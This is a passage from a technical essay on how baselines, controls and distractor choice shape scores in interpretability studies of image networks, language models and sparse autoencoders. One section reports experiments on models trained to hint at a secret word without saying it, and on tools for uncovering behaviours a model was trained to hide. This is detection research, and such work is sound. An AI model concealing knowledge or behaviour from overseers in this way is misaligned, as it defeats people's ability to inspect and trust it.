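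The assumptions behind the normalised gain might not hold. In the imaginary network from the previous section, half the units are clear, half are murky, and elimination works only on the clear ones. Participants score 75% in the ordinary test and 60% in the control, so the normalised gain is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, even though they understand half of the units.

Correcting each unit separately before averaging solves this problem. The clear units score 100% against a baseline of 70%, a gain of 1, and the murky ones score 50% against a baseline of 50%, a gain of 0, so the average is the correct 0.5. However, the baseline for a single unit is noisy. With about 30 responses per unit, its standard error is up to nine points, and if the estimate came out near 100%, the divisor would be close to zero. Subtraction has the practical advantage of giving the same result whether we correct before or after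 averaging.

There is also more than one way to correct d′. Taking the difference between two values of d′ assumes that evidence from the shortcut and evidence from the explanation simply add up. If they are independent sources of evidence, and participants combine them as well as possible, then the squares add up instead:

d′(total)² = d′(shortcut)² + d′(explanation)²

Solving for the explanation gives 1.30 for ResNet-50 and 1.18 for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 keeps its lead. Participants probably don't combine evidence that well, but the baselines alone don't guarantee that the lead disappears. We also have to assume how people use the two sources together.

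An experiment could help choose between these scales. Researchers could keep a unit's reference images and target fixed and vary only how easy the distractor is to rule out, running a separate control for each version. Since the explanation doesn't change, participants' understanding of the unit should stay roughly the same, so the best scale would be the one on which the corrected score changes least as the baseline changes.

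### How certain the reversal is

If trials are independent, the gap between the baselines is about four standard errors, but the reversal in the ranking is less certain. Subtracting the baselines leaves a lead of only 3.4 points, and the errors in both raw scores and both baselines add to its uncertainty.

Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 responses for each of 84 units, or 2,520 per network. If those responses were independent, the raw scores would have standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.8 points. Combining these with the errors of the baselines gives the reversal a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1 points, which includes zero even under this optimistic assumption.

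The assumption is optimistic because it ignores differences between units. In a pilot study, Zimmermann and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.15 in the proportion of correct answers. If the units in the main study varied by that much, each raw score would have a standard error of 0.15/√84, or 1.6 points. The standard error of the reversal would then be 2.8 points, and its interval would run from about −2 to 9.

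The difference between the networks is even less clear on the other scales. With the same errors, it is about 0.5 standard errors on d′, 0.4 on log-odds and 0.1 on normalised gain. If the baselines also vary between units as much as in the previous section's pessimistic calculation, the 3.4-point reversal on the subtraction scale falls below one standard error.

These calculations use the pilot's standard deviation only as a rough guide. The pilot compared GoogLeNet with a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool a network). Its participants were the paper's first authors and other members of their lab. Zimmermann and colleagues released the individual responses from the main study, so anyone can calculate the errors of the raw scores directly.

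The raw lead of three points is not much better supported. With a standard deviation of 0.15 across units, its standard error is 2.3 points. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of ten points, which they calculated would require 86 units per network. The number of units needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting 3.4 points with the same reliability would take nearly 750 units per network, even without allowing for noise in the baselines. For this pair of networks, the correction replaces one small, uncertain difference with another, so it gives no reason to doubt the study's finding that the two networks do not differ by a practically relevant amount.

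Correcting for the baseline could matter more for the full list of nine networks. They all scored around 80% with natural reference images, so differences of six points between their baselines would be enough to reorder much of the list. The claim of no progress in a decade depends on a comparison with GoogLeNet, which needs a baseline for GoogLeNet too.

Synthetic reference images raise the same issue. With them, the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks significantly outperformed every other network tested except GoogLeNet. Its synthetic images may be easier to recognise, but if this includes the minimally activating ones, elimination would be easier too. A control with synthetic images would show how much of the advantage remains after correction.

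### What a ranking claim needs

A researcher who wants to claim that people understand one network better than another needs a separate baseline for each. Using one network's baseline for both could create or hide a difference of several points.

The scores and baselines should also come from the same participants and the same units. The published raw scores came from a separate group of 63 crowd workers for each network, and the baselines came from other people.

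Zimmermann and colleagues dealt with differences between people in their pilot by showing the same participants units from both networks. A full experiment could extend this to the control. Each participant would see ordinary trials for some units and altered trials for others, drawn from both networks, and the next participant would see them the other way round. Nobody would see a unit twice, but every unit would end up with both a score and a baseline. This would probably reduce the noise as well, because

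variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Units with easily recognisable images may well score higher in both versions of the test. If so, the covariance between the two scores is positive, and part of the variation between units cancels out.

The claim also needs a confidence interval for the corrected difference. Showing that each baseline differs from 50%, or that the two baselines differ from each other, isn't enough. A researcher could get the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing participants and units at random with replacement, recalculating the corrected difference, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the data, because the result for these two networks is either a tie or a reversal depending on the scale.

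### Baselines in multiple-choice tests of language models

Baselines also differ when researchers rank language models with multiple-choice questions. The models usually all answer the same questions, so the baselines differ because some models are better at using shortcuts. In the image test, the judges come from the same kind of crowd, and the baselines differ mainly because each network has its own set of questions.

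*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much credit models get for eliminating wrong options. The test pools the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asks the model to match each question to its answer. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20, which mixes each question's wrong options with plausible answers to the others. The elimination credit is the accuracy a model loses when it has to use the pooled list. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, this was 0.03 for the strongest model and 0.24 for the weakest. Pooling also changed the order of some models. On ordinary questions gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 0.766 to 0.731, but on pooled ones it trailed by 0.562 to 0.583.

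The longer prompt doesn't seem to explain the losses. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as it had on ordinary questions. But some of the loss may come from guessing, because a random guess is right one time in four on an ordinary question and about one time in twenty with the pooled list. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would lose about 0.08 in accuracy with the pooled list, even if it had never eliminated wrong options on the ordinary questions.

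A closer equivalent of the control with mid-ranked images is to hide the question and show the model only the options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with 8,128 exam questions for Ukrainian judges, chosen because another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could not reliably answer them this way. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, which is above the nominal 25%. But it had picked option A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score that each model's preference for certain positions would earn by itself:

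habit score = q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + q₃g₃ + q₄g₄

Here each q is how often the model picks a position, and each g is how often the right answer is there. Llama's habit score was 28.7%, only half a point below its actual score, so reading the options helped it little. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% with a habit score of 25.0%, so it found many answers from the content of the options. The image test can keep habits from raising the baseline by putting the target in each position equally often, so that a participant who always picks the upper image scores exactly 50%. The wide gap between the two language models is harder to remove by changing the test's design. It suggests that a baseline measured with one judge may be wrong for another, which matters when researchers replace human participants with a program.

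Changing the scoring rule can also change the ranking. *Check The Scoreboard* compares how 31 language models rank on ordinary accuracy and on six other scoring schemes. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the ranking under negative marking with the option to abstain had a correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy ranking, about the same as when the prompt was reworded (0.93). When the models had to list the wrong options instead, the correlation was 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place on accuracy but came 18th on this elimination task. Ranks can shift this much easily on ARC because thirteen models were within 1.5 points of the top accuracy, but the result still suggests that picking the right answer and ruling out wrong ones are partly separate skills. Letting participants abstain in the image test would reduce lucky guesses, but it would do little to prevent answers by elimination,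 because a participant who has ruled out the corn has no reason to abstain.

A ranking can also stay nearly the same after correcting for high baselines. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024), Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 language models on 820 questions arranged in pairs. The two questions in a pair had the same two options but different right answers, so a model that ignored the question could do no better than chance. On the original questions, many of the models had beaten chance when they saw only the options. When the questions were included, the 12 models still ranked in nearly the same order on the paired set as on the original one (Kendall's τ was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt).

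Balepur and Rudinger warn against subtracting a model's options-only accuracy from its full accuracy, because a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is there. Similarly, a participant who could have ruled out the corn may have recognised the feature instead. Researchers could adapt the paired design to images by finding two units that respond to the same two photographs in opposite ways. Any cue in the photographs themselves would then help on one trial and hurt on the other. But participants could still use elimination, because each unit would have its own minimally activating references.

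## Removing or emptying the explanation

The control with mid-ranked images changed only half of what participants saw, because the minimally activating references stayed on the screen. Other researchers have gone further by removing the explanation completely, filling it with random content, replacing it with an explanation of something else, or giving the judge only the text that the model had read. These controls all produce baselines, but they measure different things.

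| What the judge receives | What a gain over this baseline measures | What can still raise the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Everything the explanation adds, including any effect of just having something to study | Cues in the options, the judge's own knowledge |
| An explanation with random content | The information in the explanation | Cues in the options and elsewhere on the screen, the judge's own knowledge |
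| An explanation of another feature | The information specific to this feature | All of the above, and anything that explanations of different features have in common |
| Only the text the model read | What the model's activations add to the text | The judge's own knowledge and skill at interpreting the text |

Swapped explanations, which are common in automated scoring, can also push a score below chance. If the swapped-in explanation describes dogs and the distractor happens to show a dog, the judge will probably pick the distractor. One swap per feature is therefore a noisy control, and researchers need to average over many swaps.

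### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, ran one of the clearest tests in which participants were given no explanation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit in GoogLeNet and covered a square of each with a plain patch. They placed one patch where it left the unit's activation highest and the other where it left the activation lowest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

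Five groups of 50 crowd workers did 18 trials each. Four groups saw nine reference images, which were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred. The fifth saw none. No group saw minimally activating images, so participants couldn't rule out the distractor by matching it to those.

The group without references chose correctly in 60% of trials. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, and the other three kinds of reference did about as well. The synthetic images therefore add seven points over the measured baseline, compared with 17 over nominal chance (50%), and the normalised gain is about 0.18 instead of 0.34. The published margins (two standard errors) are four points for the synthetic group and three for the group without references, so the seven-point difference has a margin of about five.

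People can reach 60% without references because the photographs contain clues. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested simple rules that ignore the references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied area, such as a piece of sky. A network trained to recognise objects often responds to the main object, so a participant can use the first rule without knowing anything about the particular unit.

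The baseline is higher here than in the study by Borowski and colleagues, where accuracy without references was close to chance. The difference probably comes from the new task, because both studies used the same network.

Participants with references also had to repeat their practice trials until they got them all right. The group without references did not, because its trials had no obvious right answer. That group also answered faster. Some of the seven points could therefore reflect practice or effort rather than information in the images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) kept a group without visualisations when they used a similar task to test MACO, a newer method for making synthetic images.

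### Random explanations

A random explanation avoids part of this problem, because participants in the control still have something to study. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, called theirs a "placebo explanation". Their 796 participants compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and had to say which would be more accurate in the real world. The New York model was the correct choice, because the researchers tested both models on New York listings and it was more accurate.

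The explanation was a bar chart showing how much each property of a listing, such as the number of bedrooms, mattered to the model. Some participants saw bars based on the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of linear model, and others saw bars based on SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The bars in the placebo condition had random lengths. Half of the participants saw models that used 19 numerical properties (the dense version), and the other half saw models that used eight more (the sparse version).

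Random bars contain no information about which model is better, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right in 49.5% of dense trials but 60.2% of sparse ones. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people picked the model with the lower error displayed on the screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. This strategy would have given the right answer for five of the ten dense items and six of the ten sparse ones, close to the observed accuracies. They call this account speculative and did not test it. A follow-up could balance the items so that the model with the lower displayed error is correct half the time. If the account is right, the sparse baseline should then fall to 50%.

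We can use the random bars as a separate baseline for each version:

| Explanation | Dense accuracy | Gain over random bars | Sparse accuracy | Gain over random bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 55.1% | +5.6 | 46.7% | −13.5 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | +4.6 | 54.3% | −5.9 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | +3.1 | 69.5% | +9.3 |

Ridge on sparse data looks like slightly unlucky guessing when compared with 50%, but harmful when compared with the random bars. The same change of baseline turns lasso's small gain on sparse data into a loss. These comparisons assume that the rest of the screen was equally helpful in every condition, which may not be true. For ridge and lasso, the model being explained was the regression itself, so the displayed errors could have differed from those shown with the random bars.

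Blocking a shortcut in advance, as Kim and colleagues did in HIVE by hiding the class names, is better than measuring and subtracting its effect, provided the researchers have thought of every shortcut. A placebo can also detect shortcuts they missed or tried to rule out with instructions.

### Predicting what a language model will do

In *ALMANACS* (2023), Mills, Su and colleagues asked one language model to predict how another would answer new questions, with or without explanations of its behaviour. Averaged over all topics, no explanation method beat the control without explanations.

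Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, obtained a similar result with tools that read a model's activations. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation with a model and estimated the probability that a claim was true, where the claim was that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 with the parameters renamed "a" and "b", so a claim that renaming them would change the model's behaviour is true.

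The baseline judge had only the conversation and the claim. Other judges could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an SAE with a written description of each feature, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), and a natural language autoencoder (which writes a description of an activation). None of the tools improved on the baseline for either model studied, and replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge did not change this.

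The judges did take the tools' outputs into account. Karvonen and colleagues found cases where a tool's output corrected a prediction, but other outputs missed the relevant information or were misleading, and the two effects cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly gave a cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

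The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier tests, in which an investigator looks for a behaviour that someone has trained a model to hide. The text of a conversation may reveal little about a hidden behaviour, so a judge with only the text would do badly and a tool could help more. In ordinary conversations, a capable judge can infer much more from the text, so a tool has to add information that the text doesn't already provide.

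### Readers that have only the text

The same concern applies to any method that uses a second language model, often called a verbaliser, to describe in words the activations of the model under study, the target. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States, and the verbaliser, given only the target's activations, correctly names the currency as the dollar. The verbaliser may have found the target's knowledge of the currency in the activations, or it may have found only the words "United States" there and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge.

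Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving a reader the original text and no activations. They compared it with two verbalisation methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation from a single position into the verbaliser while it processes a question. LIT inserts the activations from every position, and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, with each model acting as both target and reader. The six tasks asked for simple facts:

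| Task | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
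| Company that makes a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Constellation a star belongs to | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only reader matched LIT for Llama and beat it for Ministral. LIT did significantly better on athletes' positions for both models, and on athletes' sports for Llama. These exceptions might reflect information from the activations, but the scoring method favoured LIT, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the text-only reader tended to give wordy answers. Patchscopes also had an advantage, because it produced one output for each layer of the verbaliser and counted as correct if any of them contained the answer, but it still scored far lower than the text-only reader.

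A tie doesn't prove that LIT was reading the text from the activations, so Li and colleagues tested whether it could have been. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave its reconstructions and the same questions to an ordinary Llama, whose average accuracy was also 0.64. Llama's activations therefore contain enough of the text to account for LIT's average score, whether or not LIT works this way.

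To distinguish the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues next trained targets on facts about people who don't exist. In the first version, a person's name was a clue to the facts, as when someone with a Japanese name comes from Japan. LIT named the right country for 72% of these people, compared with 36% for a text-only reader. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on them. LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, compared with 2% for the text-only reader, so its earlier accuracy apparently came from using names to predict countries. In a third version, with invented names and invented facts, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

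The researchers also tried the reverse, with a verbaliser that had learned the invented facts and a target that had not. A faithful reading of the target's activations should have produced no correct answers. LIT averaged 27% over the six kinds of question, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts, although the two experiments may not have tested the same people. There is therefore no sign that the target's knowledge contributed anything.

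### Identical text with different secrets

Natural language autoencoders face the same objection because of how researchers train them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training then adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

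‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. A description that repeats the text can do well by this measure, since the text is what produced the activation. The verbaliser even begins its training by learning to write summaries of the text. Activation oracles have a similar weakness, because part of their training in *Activation Oracles* (2025) consists of predicting up to 20 tokens immediately before or after the activations they receive.

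*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the prompt text gives no clue to the answer. The researchers used three versions of each of four language models, trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word was "moon" for one version, "ship" for another and "snow" for the third. All three versions received the same prompts asking for the secret, none of which contained any of the words. The researchers then applied verbalisers that had been trained on the original models, which had no secrets.

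They counted how often the description of an activation named the version's own secret word and how often it named one of the other two. For this comparison they used only positions in the prompt, where the text is identical across versions. A language model processes text from left to right, so hints in its later reply can't affect the activations at these positions.

We can work out what would happen if the descriptions depended only on the text. Let m, s and n be the shares of positions at which they name "moon", "ship" and "snow". These shares would be the same for all three versions. Averaging over the versions, and ignoring descriptions that name two of the words, we get

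own word = (m + s + n)/3

another version's word = 2(m + s + n)/3

Descriptions based on the text alone would therefore name the wrong words twice as often as the right one. This is true even if the verbaliser has a favourite word, because a verbaliser that always says "moon" is right for one version and wrong for the other two. The results were very different:

| Original model | Own word | Another version's word | Own word expected from text alone |
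|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% | 4.6% |

(The last column is one third of the sum of the two measured rates.) At one position in one prompt, the description for one version of Gemma-3-12B mentioned the moon, the description for another mentioned ships, and the description for the third mentioned snow. The information must have come from the activations, because nothing else differed between the versions.

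This is strong evidence that one kind of information in the descriptions comes from something other than the text. It doesn't show the same for the rest of each description, and at least three quarters of the descriptions at these positions didn't name the secret word. The experiment also used only three secret words and four prompts, so its thousands of positions are much less varied than one would expect from so many.

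The contrast with the invented people is harder to explain. In both experiments the target had learned something that neither the text nor the verbaliser could supply, but only the secret words were recovered. Unfamiliar vocabulary might explain the zero scores for invented facts, but not the low scores for shuffled ones, which were about real countries and sports. The training methods also differ, and natural language autoencoders may be better than LIT at finding this kind of information. It may also be that a model trained to hint at one word represents that word almost all the time, whereas a model represents a person's favourite food only when that fact is needed. Applying both methods to both sets of models would help separate these explanations.

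### Where text-only baselines are still missing

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, include a text-only baseline for only some of their tests. They have one for three facts about an author that a text may reveal indirectly: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B had to identify each fact from either the text or descriptions of its own activations on that text. For almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

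They interpret this as evidence that Qwen has knowledge it can't report when asked. Their baseline only partly supports this. The text-only reader was an ordinary Qwen, while the verbaliser was a copy of Qwen with extra training in describing texts from their activations. The verbaliser also supplied between 32 and 64 descriptions of each document. The extra training and the number of descriptions could account for some of its advantage. A fairer baseline would give a copy of Qwen the same amount of training in describing documents directly from their text, and let it write as many descriptions.

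The text-only baseline also depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so the text contained clues that Qwen did not use. Descriptions that beat the text-only baseline for Qwen might add nothing for Opus.

Bazzani and Mossing report another text-only comparison, this time for reconstructing activations. They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always predicting the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. One of their autoencoders, which reads activations from 12 consecutive positions, reaches about 0.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reaches 0.64. With 0.64 as the baseline, the normalised gain is (0.8 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.44. This autoencoder's descriptions also copy long stretches of the text, sharing 11.2 consecutive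 tokens with it on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

Bazzani and Mossing describe no text-only baseline for their tests of secret words, misleading hints or mental arithmetic. The secret-word test probably needs one least, given the results with identical text. In the hint test, a judge uses a description to decide whether a misleading hint caused Qwen's wrong answer. They matched the questions on difficulty, but a reader might still be able to tell from a question's wording whether Qwen would have got it wrong without the hint.

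The mathematics test most needs a baseline. Qwen must answer each problem without writing down any working, and a judge checks whether any of five descriptions mentions a plausible technique for solving it. A verbaliser that recovered only the problem from the activations could suggest a plausible technique itself, even if Qwen had used a different one or had guessed. A baseline of descriptions written from the problem text alone would show how often this happens.

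## How the choice of wrong answers sets the score

The controls in the previous section changed only the explanation. Researchers can also keep the explanation and change the distractors, which can move a score from nearly perfect to nearly chance. Suppose a feature activates only on sentences about goalkeepers, and its explanation is "football". A judge will almost always choose a sentence about a goalkeeper over one about tax law, but she can only guess if the distractor is about a striker.

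### Word intrusion

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the six-word intruder test, which they called word intrusion, to find out whether the themes in a topic model are meaningful to people. The five genuine words were the topic's most probable ones. Eight crowd workers answered each item, and a topic's score was the share who picked the intruder.

The intruder was a random word with a low probability in the topic being tested, since a more probable word might belong with the other five. It also had a high probability in some other topic, since participants might otherwise pick it out just for being obscure.

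The first condition doesn't guarantee that the intruder is unrelated to the topic. If a model has one topic about football and another about rugby, "scrum" would be a much harder intruder for the football topic than "senate". Of the three models Chang and colleagues compared, the correlated topic model, which lets topics occur together, was usually the best at predicting new text, but people did worst on its topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that some of its intruders may have come from closely related topics. If so, its questions were harder than those for the other two models, and its low score partly reflects the distractors.

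A score can fall below nominal chance, which is 1/6 here. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words, so at most 1/8 of them found the real intruder.

The second condition keeps out very obscure words, but the intruder can still be much rarer than the words around it, because a word can be prominent in a narrow topic and uncommon everywhere else. If the topic's words are "year", "people", "time", "world" and "man", a participant can pick out "phonon" without considering whether the other five have anything in common. Hoyle and colleagues asked participants whether they were familiar with the words, which helps identify such cases but doesn't prevent them.

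In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) showed participants four words from a topic and one intruder, whose frequency in the corpus had to match the average frequency of the topic's words. This kept participants from finding the intruder by choosing the rarest word. But if the match were exact, the intruder would never be the most common or the rarest of the five words, because an average lies between the highest and lowest values. Someone who knew the frequencies could rule out those two words and guess among the other three, raising expected accuracy from 20% to 33%. A program could do this, though people are unlikely to. Drawing the intruder's frequency from the same range as the other words' frequencies, instead of fixing it at their average, would remove this cue.

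The texts in this study were articles from eight philosophy of science journals, and the judges were philosophy students. Prouteau and colleagues found that choosing an intruder from a specialised corpus takes extra care, because a word from a different topic may still be close in meaning to the topic's words. In a second task, they deliberately paired each topic with its most similar neighbour and asked participants whether eight words came from one topic or two.

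### Intruders for sparse autoencoder features

Paulo and Belrose built their version of the task for features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They sorted the snippets that activate a feature into deciles by how strongly they activate it. For each item, they picked a random decile and drew four 32-token snippets from it. The intruder came from texts that activate other features but not this one. They marked the activating tokens in the four genuine snippets and random tokens in the intruder, using the average number of marks in the other four, rounded down. The judge saw the five snippets as a numbered list and gave the intruder's number. A feature's score was the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles.

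The two researchers were the human judges for 56 features. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% in the highest deciles, against a nominal chance of 20%. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Weakly activating snippets were harder, although the clearest features stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Two people's scores on a smaller set of 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. As with the automated judges of images, high agreement doesn't show how either kind of judge finds the answer.

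A judge could identify the intruder from several surface differences. Some features activate on runs of adjacent tokens, while random marks will usually be scattered. The intruder may also differ in subject or format. If a feature activates on "hereby", its four snippets may all come from contracts, and an intruder from a recipe will stand out even to a judge who never noticed the word.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much the marks can reveal. Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. The judge saw five stretches of 33 residues with some residues marked. Four stretches were centred on a point where the feature was strongly active, and the fifth was the intruder. When the intruder had the right number of marks in random positions, a program given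 only the marks' positions found it 80.4% of the time, because its middle residue was usually unmarked. Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied the intruder's marks from another stretch that activated the feature, and the program's accuracy fell to 20.4%, almost exactly the nominal chance rate of 20%.

The number of marks was still a smaller cue. Choosing the stretch whose count was furthest from the median was right 24.2% of the time, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more accurate when the intruder's count was the odd one out. Jedryszek and Crook estimate that the cue added about three points to the judge's overall accuracy. Random marks in text could give similar cues, but how much they help depends on how regularly a feature's real activations are spaced.

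Paulo and Belrose also tested intruders that were much more similar to the genuine snippets. All five snippets activated the same feature, but the intruder came from a different activation decile. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary intruders, and close to chance when the two deciles were near each other. Llama 3.1 70B did best, at 51%, when four snippets came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. With the deciles reversed, its accuracy was about 13%, below chance. The judge may have treated the strongly activating intruder as the clearest example of the pattern and rejected one of the weaker snippets instead.

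If these features were simply present or absent, snippets from different deciles should look alike and accuracy should stay near 20% for every pair. The 51% result suggests that many features are more complicated than that. A test with an ordinary intruder can't reveal this, because a judge can find the odd one out just by recognising the feature's general subject.

### Where to put the pass mark

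Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 features of Boltz-1, with 24 to 54 trials each. They counted a feature as interpretable if the judge's accuracy was at least 50%. Their code also records whether the accuracy was significantly above the nominal 20% on a binomial test, a much easier standard. The table shows what each standard requires for a feature with 42 trials, the median number.

| Pass mark | Correct answers needed in 42 trials | Features that passed |
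|---|---|---|
| Binomial test, p < 0.05 | 14 (33%) | 61 of 141 |
| Accuracy of at least 50% | 21 (50%) | 17 of 141 |

A report on the same trials could therefore describe 43% of the features as interpretable, or 12%. Luck explains little of the difference, because only about seven features would have passed the binomial test if the judge had been guessing every time. Most of the 61 features probably have a pattern that the judge could sometimes recognise, though perhaps only rarely. If the judge either knows the answer or guesses, 33% accuracy means knowing it in about one trial in six, and 50% accuracy means three in eight.

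Neither pass mark depends on what the judge recognised. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picked the stretch with the most unusual mixture of marked amino acids, using no other information. Its accuracy over all 5,640 trials was 36.3%, slightly better than Claude's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with Claude as the judge also passed with the rule. Responding to a particular amino acid is a valid property for a feature, but the result gives little reason to think that Claude noticed anything else, such as where in the protein the amino acid occurs. The instructions had also encouraged Claude to consider the amino acids first.

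In 150 trials, spread over 93 features, the intruder happened to have the same most common marked amino acid as the genuine stretches, so looking for a different amino acid didn't help. Claude's accuracy on these trials was 15.3%, compared with 34.6% on the other trials for the same features. With 150 trials, 15.3% is compatible with guessing. This wasn't a planned experiment, but it shows that Claude's success depended on the intruders having different amino acids.

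A strict pass mark can also exclude features with a clear biological meaning. One feature scored 42% and failed, although it activated about six times as often at known zinc-binding sites as expected for the two amino acids involved. The intruder test could not measure this because the judge was mostly comparing amino acids.

A low score can also come from the test's settings. Jedryszek and Crook checked the judge on 20 features that each respond to one known amino acid. When they limited its answers to 16 tokens, it scored 17%, about what guessing would give. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these known cases, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the token limit for evidence that the features were meaningless.

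### Descriptions that fit many features

Scores for written explanations have a related weakness. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites a case in which a unit activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still received a high score. The error shows up only in texts that use "stop" in some other phrase, and randomly chosen texts rarely do.

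We can see how much this matters in a yes/no test. Suppose the judge follows the explanation exactly and answers "yes" whenever a text contains "stop". She gets every positive item right. If h is the share of negative items that contain "stop", she gets 1 − h of those right, so

balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + (1 − h)] = 1 − h/2

She scores 0.999 if one negative item in 500 contains "stop", 0.95 if one in ten does, and 0.5 if all of them do. Even 0.95 looks excellent for an explanation that leaves out half of the phrase.

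In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. A judge given this label could do well on each of them when the wrong answers were random texts, but the label wouldn't help anyone tell the features apart. In their notes, the experts mentioned differences that the labels omit, such as whether a feature activates in algebra or in scientific writing.

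These figures probably overstate how common the problem is in a typical set of features. Many of the labels concern singular and plural nouns and verbs, so the collection covers a narrow range of grammar in great detail. Some features that share a label are also in different layers or models, where a researcher may not need to distinguish them. McCann expects automatically written labels to be shared at least as often, but he did not test any.

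McCann proposes taking negative texts from a feature's closest neighbours. For a feature f, the researcher finds the features that most often activate on the same texts. For each neighbour g, the researcher collects pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the text that activates f higher. A description that fits f and g equally well should score about 0.5, however well it does against random texts. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much work as an ordinary score. He has not yet run it with a judge.

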